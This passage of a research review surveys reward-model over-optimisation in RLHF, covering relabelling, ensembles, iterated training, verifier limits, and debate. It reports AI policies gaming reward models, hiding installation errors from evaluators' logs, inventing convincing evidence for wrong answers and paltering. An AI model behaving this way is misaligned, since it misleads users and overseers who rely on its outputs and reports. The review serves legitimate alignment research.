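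The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, it is more likely that reward and divergence both grow, and target value may grow with them. They expect worse results when developers cap the divergence or keep adjusting β to hold it at a set level. Once the reward is large, the policy gains more by trading quality for more extreme errors than by making its extreme outputs rarer.

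They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 outputs of the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed except for Starling's on random tokens, where the evidence was ambiguous.

Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also used an optimisation method to search for high-scoring text. The best text it found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. This is reassuring about the two small models tested, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. The tests also measured only the tail of the score, and Kwa and colleagues inferred the tail of the error from it.

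If reward models have light-tailed errors, the fall in the gold score that Gao and colleagues observed needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that error and value are dependent, meaning that the features a policy exploits to raise its score also make its outputs worse. They mention other possibilities, such as heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models.

Error that depends on target value can be harmful even when it is normally distributed and averages zero at every level of target value. In one example, the error is large for middling outputs and absent for all others. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs, so stricter selection no longer raises target value without limit.

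### Relabelling a tail that labellers rarely see

A catastrophic policy of this kind could easily escape relabelling, because its extreme outputs are too rare for a random sample to catch reliably.

Instead of sampling at random, the developer can generate a million outputs, sort them by reward, and send the top few to labellers, since scoring outputs takes little compute. If one output in 100,000 is extreme, the million will contain about ten. If the labellers reject one of these in favour of an answer that scores a million points lower, that single comparison adds about 10 to the average training loss over 100,000 comparisons, because the Bradley-Terry penalty for a confident mistake grows in proportion to the gap in scores. Correcting the mistake would therefore greatly reduce the training loss.

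The correction reaches only that output and others that the network treats as similar. Most of the tail is still missing from the data, and the next policy may find another extreme error there. A cap on the reward is more dependable. Kwa and colleagues note that it prevents catastrophic Goodhart, and it needs no labels. However, it also hides real extremes, such as the very large gains and losses that a stock-trading system should account for.

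Labeller error can also have a heavy tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, more speculatively, that if a measure has no extreme values but the goal can be extremely bad, the error inherits the goal's lower tail. Suppose labellers rate a plausible answer at 6, but its true value is −1,000 because of the damage that acting on it would cause. The labeller error is then 1,006 points. Sorting by reward would not single this answer out, because 6 is an ordinary score, and a cap on the reward would not affect it for the same reason. More labels would not help either, because the labellers would approve the answer again.

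### Averaging several reward models

In 2023, two groups tested whether training several reward models and combining their scores could reduce error without new labels. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data, varying only the random seed. They used a gold model in place of labellers and, in some experiments, reversed 25% of its labels to imitate human disagreement. They compared the average of the five scores with two more cautious rules, one that takes the lowest score and one that subtracts a penalty for disagreement among the models.

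Best-of-n sampling produced no over-optimisation under either cautious rule, even at 12,500 samples, while plain averaging still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

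Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more guarded conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. These reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but on two of the three tasks, two models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different outputs from the same set of sixteen more than half the time.

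Combining reward models with different pretraining worked better than combining reward models that differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than using a single reward model. But all the combined reward models shared some errors. Summarizers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for quality wrote summaries that were too long, and the chatbot overused formulaic answer formats.

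Afrin and Shihab express the limit as a formula. If each of J reward models has an error made up of a shared part c and an independent individual part u, the variance of the average error is

Var(c) + Var(u) / J

Suppose half of the model error variance of 0.20 in the earlier example is shared across reward models and half is specific to each one. Labeller error adds 0.05, which is also shared if all the models learn from the same people. Averaging five models then reduces the total error variance from 0.25 to 0.17 and raises the worth of an output scoring 3 from 2.40 to 2.56. Averaging an unlimited number of models would raise it only to 2.61, compared with 2.86 for perfect relabelling.

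A penalty for disagreement between reward models acts only on the error individual to each model. Afrin and Shihab prove that the models' scores alone are not enough to identify shared error, and that identifying it requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

The experiments were small and showed modest gains from averaging the evaluators' scores. With five evaluators and 32 candidate answers to each of 120 school maths problems, selecting by the average score gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than selecting by a single evaluator's score. No other way of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain average. The model writing the answers solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, which limits what the test could detect.

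*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar limit when language models act as evaluators in policy training. Using several evaluators gave a smoother reward than using one, but with extended training the reward kept rising while accuracy on maths problems fell, as happened with a single evaluator.

Fresh human labels can provide the outside measure that an ensemble lacks, so they can reveal any error that all the reward models share, except labeller error.

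## Extremal Goodhart where people can still judge the outputs

On-policy relabelling works best when policy training has moved the outputs far from the reward model's training data, the reward model overrates them, and people can tell at a glance that they are bad. In that case, nearly all of the error is model error, which new labels can remove.

### A worked example with answer length

Suppose labellers prefer longer answers up to 150 words, because these contain more information, and regard anything beyond that as padding. Human judgement rises by one point for every 50 words, reaches 3 at 150 words, and then falls at the same rate. The first comparisons cover answers of 50 to 150 words. In that range labellers always prefer the longer answer, so the reward model learns to give an answer of L words a score of L/50.

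Policy training then makes the answers longer, until the KL penalty stops the growth at about 400 words. The reward model scores these answers at 8, and labellers would give them −2. If a patient expert would also give them −2, the whole ten-point gap is reward model error.

In the second round, labellers compare 400-word answers with 150-word answers from an earlier policy. The reward model gives the longer answer a 99.3% chance of winning, but labellers choose the shorter one 99.3% of the time. The average loss on these comparisons is about 5, so retraining pushes the scores strongly toward the labellers' choices.

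Nobody has yet labelled an answer between 150 and 400 words, so the new scores in that range depend on how the network generalises. If the network fits a parabola through the correct values at 50, 150 and 400 words, the score peaks at about 188 words. Labellers would rate answers of that length at 2.25, so a policy that moves there gains 4.25 points in the second round, and later rounds can add at most another 0.75.

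The choice of pairs matters. Suppose labellers compare only answers from the new policy, which are 350 to 450 words long. They prefer the shorter ones, so the reward model learns that extra length hurts in that range. But the labellers never compare these answers with the earlier, shorter ones. A parabola that matches the two observed trends peaks at 250 words, where human judgement is only 1.

Gao and colleagues illustrate extremal Goodhart with answer length. They also report that optimised policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

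### Early comparisons of fixed and updated reward models

Before RLHF became common in language models, researchers had found that policies exploit fixed reward models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. In one test, they collected all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout it, using a program that knew the true reward. The robot experiments used 700 labels under either schedule, so only the timing of the labels differed.

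Collecting labels only early in training gave poor results. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. Christiano and colleagues explain that the policy kept reaching new situations, so a reward model trained on early play captured only part of the true reward. They conclude that people need to give feedback throughout training.

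Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested reward models that had already learned from a full training run in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their standard method started the agent on expert demonstrations and then collected up to 6,800 labels, most of them during training. They froze the reward model from the best run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

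The frozen model did not do significantly better than continual updating in any of the nine games, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games the predicted reward rose sharply while the true score collapsed. If a shortage of labels were the only problem, the frozen model should have made learning easier. The reward model had been accurate enough for the agent it was trained alongside, but the new agent found different behaviour that the model overrated.

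When the reward model was continually updated, labellers could mark such behaviour down once it became common. Ibarz and colleagues still saw the true score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but they found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, made this comparison with language models and human labellers. They split the labellers' preference comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. When they trained a policy against one model and scored its outputs with both, the scores agreed at first, but the second model's scores then fell below the first's. They caution that two such models may share errors.

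They blamed the divergence on a lack of data at high scores, so they had crowdworkers label outputs from their best policies in repeated rounds. Because RLHF tends to make a policy's answers less varied, they collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once. In the length example, this would provide the pairs that compare long answers with short ones.

In a controlled test, they trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons of outputs mainly from models without RLHF. They trained another on the same number of comparisons, split equally between those outputs, outputs selected by best-of-n sampling, and outputs of RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is direct evidence that fresh comparisons help even when the total number of labels stays the same, although the best-of-n data may account for part of the gain.

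In the same project, Bai and colleagues also found a failure that more labels of the same kind would not have fixed. Many early policies gave exaggerated responses to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. People could easily see the problem. But crowdworkers had chosen the more harmful of two responses in the harmlessness data, so the reward model learned what to avoid and little about what an excellent response would look like. The researchers reduced the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in policy training, and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best response instead.

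### Measuring the rise and fall

These experiments showed that over-optimisation happens but did not give a formula for its size, so Gao and colleagues set out to find one. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its labels had between 3 million and 3 billion. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and held back a tenth for testing.

The best-of-n formula given earlier, written here as d(a − bd) with d the square root of the KL divergence, has a counterpart for reinforcement learning with its own values of a and b:

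d(a − b log d)

Both formulas use d because, for small changes to a policy, the reward grows in proportion to the change and the KL divergence grows with its square. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

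Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying different forms on their data. They settled on the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is less reliable near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

They attribute the falling term, which contains b, mostly to extremal Goodhart. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, which they interpret as greater robustness. In reinforcement learning, a was almost the same for every size of reward model, so size mattered mainly through the falling term.

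In one of their examples, a reward model with 12 million parameters gave a high score to an answer that any labeller would have rejected. The question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The highest-scoring of 10 answers was "A sponge", but the highest-scoring of 1,000 was a description of a tornado. The reward model scored the sponge at 0.23 and the tornado at 0.90, while the gold model scored them at 0.48 and −0.34.

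The curves alone do not prove that extremal Goodhart caused the fall. If it did, and the gold model scores the new outputs correctly, then retraining the reward model on outputs from beyond the peak should reduce the fall.

### What the curve implies for several rounds

The reinforcement-learning formula gives a prediction for iterated RLHF. Suppose a developer divides a total distance d into k equal rounds and retrains the reward model before each one. Each round covers a distance of d/k, so it raises the gold score by

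(d/k) × (a − b log(d/k))

Adding up k such gains, and using log(d/k) = log d − log k, gives

d(a − b log d + b log k)

Gao and colleagues give the same formula in their discussion of iterated RLHF. Over the same total distance d, k rounds gain b × d × log k more than a single round.

The derivation explicitly assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up across rounds. It also requires each round to continue from the policy the previous round produced.

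For example, if a is 0.33 and b is 0.1, the gold score in a single round peaks at about 1, at a distance of about 10. The table shows what happens if the policy moves twice as far.

| Number of rounds | Distance per round | Final gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.38 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 4.77 |

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 1.39. This agrees in direction with Asghari and colleagues' report that relabelling brings larger gains when rounds are shorter.

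The formula cannot hold for very many rounds, because log k grows without limit. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and expect it to fail below some minimum distance per round. The unlimited gain comes from the steep start of the fitted curve, which is the part they trust least. The best-of-n curve has a finite starting slope, and the same calculation gives d(a − bd/k). As k grows, the falling term shrinks towards zero and the total approaches ad, so the predicted benefit of more rounds is limited.

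The assumption that a stays constant is also doubtful. If it did, and every round ran to its own peak, each round would add as much as the first and the policy would improve at a steady rate indefinitely. Bai and colleagues found signs that progress gets harder, because the differences between answers become harder to learn as the answers improve. Their final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time on the original outputs, 70% on best-of-n outputs and 67% on outputs from RLHF policies.

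### Four rounds in simulation

The most detailed test of repeated relabelling is *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 million or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared the policy's answers with each other for 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

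With each round, the gap between the learned reward and the gold reward narrowed and the gold score improved. In the first round, the gold score became negative once KL divergence exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, however the researchers combined the data, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. This supports the view that much of the first-round fall in gold score came from the reward model's errors on unfamiliar outputs.

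They compared three ways of using the comparisons:

| Training data for the new reward model | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|
| All comparisons from every round | Highest gold scores, especially at KL divergences of 50 to 200 |
| A sample from every round, equal in size to one round | Slightly better than the latest comparisons alone |
| The latest comparisons only | Much better than the first round, but below the pooled data |

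By the fourth round, the pooled dataset was four times as large as the other two, and Wolf and colleagues point out that more data also reduces over-optimisation in a single round. The other two rows separate the effect of fresh outputs from the effect of more data. A reward model trained on only the latest comparisons had no more data than the first one but still did much better, so fresh outputs help in themselves. The equal-sized sample did only slightly better than the latest comparisons, so the advantage of pooling probably comes mostly from the extra data.

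Combining the reward models from successive rounds worked less well than pooling the comparisons. Averaging the smaller models' scores or parameters gave no clear gain over using the latest model. With the larger models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling by the fourth round.

Restarting each round from the original policy gave the most reliable results. A policy that continued from the end of the previous round over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, while a policy that restarted each round and sampled data the same way kept improving.

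Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy still produces. If a policy writes only 400-word answers, a corrected reward model has no 150-word answers to reward, so relabelling can repair the reward model without repairing the policy.

They also tried a compromise that started each round partway between the previous starting point and the latest policy. Results improved steadily and were better with the larger reward model, but this method could not correct the most severely over-optimised runs.

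These results limit the use of the k-round formula, which describes a policy that continues from one round to the next. That approach failed in this experiment, although the policy trained well past the peak before each relabelling. Restarting the policy worked better, but then the distances do not add up as the formula assumes.

Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and every method still showed some over-optimisation after four. The average scores also did not show part of the problem. Wolf and colleagues rescaled the learned and gold rewards to the same mean and variance and compared their full distributions. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence, most rapidly in the first round.

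Further rounds might eventually reach a stable point, where training a policy against the reward model and relabelling the policy's outputs would produce the same reward model again. The reward model would then be as accurate as it could be on the outputs it encourages. Existing theory guarantees steady convergence to such a point only if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues note that reinforcement learning generally violates this condition.

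### Larger models and newer evidence

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of this four-round experiment with much larger models. The evidence on how policy size affects over-optimisation is also thin. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and showed almost the same gap between reward and gold scores. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) still cites this comparison as the evidence on policy size for RLHF with a separate reward model.

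Larger simulations do exist for a single round. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They asked how far a policy can usefully move for a given amount of data. In their mathematical model, the gain in gold reward is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

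Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across responses, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The second limit holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about the rest. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM random draws.

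If pM is 1,000, the limit on the gain stops rising at a KL divergence of 7.6, where it is 3.9σ. With ten times as many comparisons, the limit stops rising at a divergence of 9.9, where it is 4.45σ, only 14% higher. The predicted dependence on the number of comparisons fitted the simulations well, with R² values of 97% to 99%.

This result does not limit how well iterated RLHF can perform. In the model, developers choose the pairs without any information about the rewards, whereas on-policy relabelling uses earlier labels to decide which outputs to examine next. The model also treats the rewards of different responses as independent. Real reward models learn because similar answers tend to have similar value, so labels from one round can help the policy find better answers for the next.

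*Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports a more recent multi-round experiment in which the language model GPT-4.1 was the labeller. The initial comparisons favoured answers with a certain bias, and early policy training spread this bias to nearly all outputs. In each new round, GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts. The researchers pooled these rankings with the earlier data and restarted from the initial policy, as Wolf and colleagues recommend. Later rounds suppressed the bias but also brought smaller gains in answer quality.

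The bias declined because the new comparisons diluted the older ones that had favoured it, not because GPT-4.1 had learned to reject it. By the time of relabelling, both answers in most new pairs were biased, so the new comparisons contained little information about the bias.

Newer evidence shows that retraining a reward model on examples of a known flaw does not guarantee a repair. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) studied policies trained for clinical counselling and creative writing. The researchers searched the outputs for suspicious patterns during training and subtracted penalties for them from the reward. As an alternative, they retrained the reward model on the behaviours they had found, but the policy still exploited it. The old and new reward models had almost the same accuracy on test comparisons, 78.5% and 78.6%. Retraining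 may have changed the relevant scores too little, or the policy may have moved on to other overrated patterns.

How often outputs are checked may also matter. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tested random audits that use a gold reward to find overrated outputs and fine the policy for them. Frequent audits with small fines improved quality, while rare audits with large fines barely changed it, even though the expected fine was the same. However, frequent audits require more gold scores, so the comparison does not show which schedule makes better use of a fixed number of labels.

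### Why simulated labellers cannot be wrong

In simulations with a gold model, the same model supplies the labels and sets the standard of success, so labeller error is zero by construction. These experiments can show how well relabelling brings a reward model closer to its labeller, but not whether the labeller is right.

In the riddle example, the best of 30,000 answers described a pothole, and the gold model scored it 0.55, slightly above the 0.48 it gave "A sponge". In the simulation, the pothole therefore counts as the better answer. A reward model that learned this preference would count as more accurate, and further labels from the gold model would only reinforce it.

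The gold model may also become less reliable on heavily optimised outputs, where extremal Goodhart matters most. It is itself a reward model trained on a limited set of human comparisons, and these outputs can be unlike any in that set. The gold score could keep rising after people had begun to dislike the answers. Gao and colleagues mention a related concern, that errors in different reward models may be correlated. If the learned model and the gold model both score the same outputs too highly, a policy can raise both scores by exploiting the shared error, without giving better answers.

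Ibarz and colleagues compared simulated and human labels and found similar results in most games. Human labels did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, partly because labellers rewarded behaviour that only looked promising.

Human labels do not solve the problem if the same kind of people also judge the result. In the equal-sized comparison by Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers both provided the labels and evaluated the final policies. If crowdworkers had systematically preferred some kind of bad answer, a policy that produced more answers of that kind would have won the comparison.

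## Extremal Goodhart where people misjudge the outputs too

Labellers can see at a glance that a 400-word answer is padded, but they find it much harder to spot one false step in a long proof or an invented quotation supporting a confident argument. When policy training reaches outputs like these, both the reward model and the labellers overrate them. Relabelling then makes the reward model better at predicting the labellers' mistaken ratings.

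Suppose the policy can answer hard questions with either a plain correct answer or a polished wrong one, and labellers prefer the polished one 70% of the time. An early reward model that has never seen such pairs scores both kinds equally, so policy training leaves their proportions unchanged. If the developers then relabel, they can estimate the labellers' preference to within about nine percentage points with 100 comparisons, and to within about one with 10,000. With enough comparisons, the Bradley-Terry scores favour the wrong answers by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points. If β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of wrong to correct answers by 5.4. Relabelling has corrected the reward model's error about what labellers prefer, but if the two kinds of answer were equally common before, training on the new scores raises the share of wrong answers from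 50% to 84%.

### Labels that fit two accounts equally well

More labels cannot reveal this kind of mistake. Suppose labellers approve 1,000 proofs. One hypothesis is that all the proofs are correct. Another is that 400 contain a false step that these labellers never notice in the time they have. Both hypotheses predict 1,000 approvals. Bayes' rule updates the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to each observation, which is 1 for every label here. A developer who initially thought the first hypothesis twice as likely as the second will still think so after a million labels.

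Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a version of this argument for automatic checks. In the training they study, a program called a verifier accepts or rejects each response, for instance by running code against a set of tests, and the policy earns a reward of 1 or 0. The verifier never changes and never rejects a correct response, but it accepts some wrong ones. A monitor may use the complete training record, which includes every prompt, response and verdict as well as the policy's parameters and gradients. They prove three limits:

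1. No monitor can distinguish a run with accepted errors from a run with none.
2. Even a monitor that knows accepted errors exist cannot guarantee to say which accepted responses are wrong. For any accepted response, some account consistent with the verifier makes the monitor wrong at least half the time.
3. No method of adjusting the training can guarantee to make accepted errors rarer without also making correct responses rarer.

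The proof compares two runs with the same starting policy, verifier and random draws. They differ only in which accepted responses are really correct. Both runs begin with the same prompt and response, so the verifier gives the same reward and the policy changes in the same way. The same holds at every later step, so the two runs produce identical records. A monitor must therefore give the same answer for both runs, and that answer is wrong for one of them.

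The third limit follows from swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong". Suppose the accepted responses fall into two families, A and B. Training should make B rarer if A is correct, but the same change does harm if B is correct, and the record does not show which family is correct. A KL penalty does not help, because it uses only the policy and the verifier's rewards.

These limits apply to guarantees that hold under every account consistent with the verifier. Someone who knows what the task requires may be able to rule out one of the accounts, and a monitor with that knowledge can succeed. The limits remain if the verifier is allowed to reject some correct responses, because that only adds accounts.

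Accepted errors can become more common even though the reward does not favour them over correct responses. In Moya and colleagues' simplest example, a policy chooses between one correct response, one accepted error and one rejected response. The ratio of accepted errors to correct responses grows whenever accepted errors are already more common. In a larger simulation, correctness rose when errors began as 10% of accepted responses, rose and then fell when they began as 30%, and fell throughout when they began as half.

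Extending the three limits from verifiers to human labellers is an inference. It requires above all that labellers follow a fixed rule of judgement, giving the same output the same verdict, or the same odds of each verdict, whichever account is true. Labellers who hear that a program they approved later crashed, and judge the next one differently, do not follow such a rule, because the truth now affects their labels. Retraining the reward model does not avoid the limits, because the new model depends only on the labels and the proof already allows for queries chosen using earlier results.

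The inference also assumes that the developers know of no reliable link between approval and correctness. Suppose they know that each labeller independently approves 90% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. An answer labelled twenty times would then get about 18 approvals if it is correct and about 13 if it is wrong, which is usually enough to tell whether it is correct. But 65% is an average over wrong answers, and policy training favours the ones that labellers approve most often. Some of those may get as many approvals as correct answers do.

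### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves related results about a mathematical model of a human evaluator. The evaluator sees only part of what an AI system did, forms beliefs about the rest, and compares runs by their expected value under those beliefs.

In one of their examples, an agent has to install a software package and the evaluator reads a log. The agent can install the package with normal logging, install it while hiding any error messages, or skip it. If the log doesn't mention the package, the evaluator cannot tell a skipped installation from a hidden failure.

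Suppose, for illustration, that a successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and a skipped installation 0, and that installation succeeds half the time. An evaluator who thinks an empty log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure values that log at −0.6.

| Agent's behaviour | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Install with normal logging | 0.5 | 0.5 |
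| Install and hide errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.6 |

RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. With these numbers, hiding errors increases the agent's reward unless the evaluator thinks an empty log conceals a failure more than 83% of the time. In simulations of this example, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the policy looks better to the evaluator than the truly best policy does, and the evaluator overestimates it by more. A sceptical evaluator can cause the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the agent spends effort proving that it did the work, for example by filling the log with detail that the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.5) that if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, and RLHF prefers a policy that is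 not truly the best to one that is, the preferred policy must show at least one of these faults relative to the other.

A developer might hope to correct for the evaluator's limited view by modelling it. Theorem 5.2 shows how far this can go. Write G for the true values of all possible runs and B for the table of the evaluator's beliefs, so that the evaluator's estimates are B·G. If some other set of values G′ satisfies B·G′ = 0, then

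B·(G + G′) = B·G

and the evaluator would make exactly the same choices if the true values were G + G′. Even unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of B cannot separate the two.

The installation example contains such an ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. Suppose an evaluator who sees that log thinks there is a 10% chance that errors would have been hidden. The comparisons then show only that runs with this log are worth 6 on average. Both kinds of success could be worth 6. But success with normal logging could also be worth 5 and success with error hiding turned on 15, since 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6, and in that case an agent should hide its errors.

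In four test cases with a simulated evaluator, ordinary RLHF never found the truly best policy. A version that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. This version was given exact knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs, which no developer has about real people. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred values, but their proof covers only cases without ambiguity.

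People may also misjudge outputs they can see in full. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extend the model to an evaluator who can read every line of a proof but lacks the skill to tell whether it is correct. Suppose the evaluator values correctness at 10 points and clarity at 2, and mistakes a clear but wrong proof for a correct one. The evaluator gives it 12 points, although by their own standard it is worth 2. A developer who knew what the evaluator believed could treat the 12 as the value of a clear and correct proof, and so learn something true about the evaluator's values from a mistaken label. This would let developers learn more from existing labels without changing anyone's judgement. The proposal is so far theoretical, and Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to approximate what evaluators believe.

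### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how RLHF changes people's judgement of a model's outputs. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests.

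The reading experiments used two reward models, one trained on general chat preferences and one on human judgements of arguments from this task. The programming experiment had no learned reward model and instead rewarded the policy for passing each problem's two simplest tests, which imitated how the evaluators checked programs. For each task, people judged outputs for 250 questions from the models before and after training. The table gives the results, and its last column covers only the questions that both models got wrong.

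| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three experiments, while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They did not put in less effort. Reading evaluators used the full three minutes for both models, and programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

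After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

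Labeller error grew as training proceeded. Wen and colleagues did not test relabelling, but these evaluators would have approved about two-thirds of the wrong reading-comprehension answers if asked to relabel them. In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for true correctness instead. Correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often, which supports the same diagnosis.

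They also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their detector worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF.

A later replication by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on part of this evidence. They examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the passage, so these models could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. The policy was given only about the first 480 tokens of each passage, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question, so it could seldom learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to persuade.

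Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original policy had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not test the task-specific reward model or repeat the human study.

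The programming experiment had a milder form of the problem, since the code cut short about a third of the task descriptions. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of their critique, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. In a reply included in the post, the original team defends withholding the passage as a way to imitate labellers with no time to check long documents, and adds that cutting long inputs is common in practice.

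The replication weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, at least for the reading task. Even so, the evaluators had the passage, used all their time, and still approved most of the wrong answers the trained model gave them. The human results are therefore still evidence that people can misjudge optimised outputs, but they do not show how often standard training produces such outputs. In the corrected experiment, 28% of the answers were still wrong, and no one measured whether people could spot them.

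*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured harm through people's decisions instead of their ratings. Participants chose products after talking to an AI shopping assistant, and the researchers compared assistants before and after RLHF. The harm from paltering, which means misleading someone with selected true statements, nearly doubled after RLHF, making it the most harmful tactic studied. Fact-checking each sentence would not catch paltering.

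### Giving the judge a critic

If labellers misjudge outputs, the remedy has to change how they judge. One proposal is debate, in which a second AI system argues against an answer before the labeller decides. That system can point to a real mistake in a wrong answer but would have to invent one in a right answer. If the labeller can tell real mistakes from invented ones, the labels begin to depend on which answers are right.

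Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind with an AI judge instead of a person. The policy, a version of the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved competition-style maths problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions and stayed fixed during training. In the debate version, the policy also played a critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the remaining share. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy and to train a third policy for comparison.

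| Training signal | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then declined while the reward kept rising, but with debate, accuracy held steady after the peak. This difference matters more in practice than the smaller gap, because a developer who has no true answers cannot see when accuracy peaks and so would not know when to stop.

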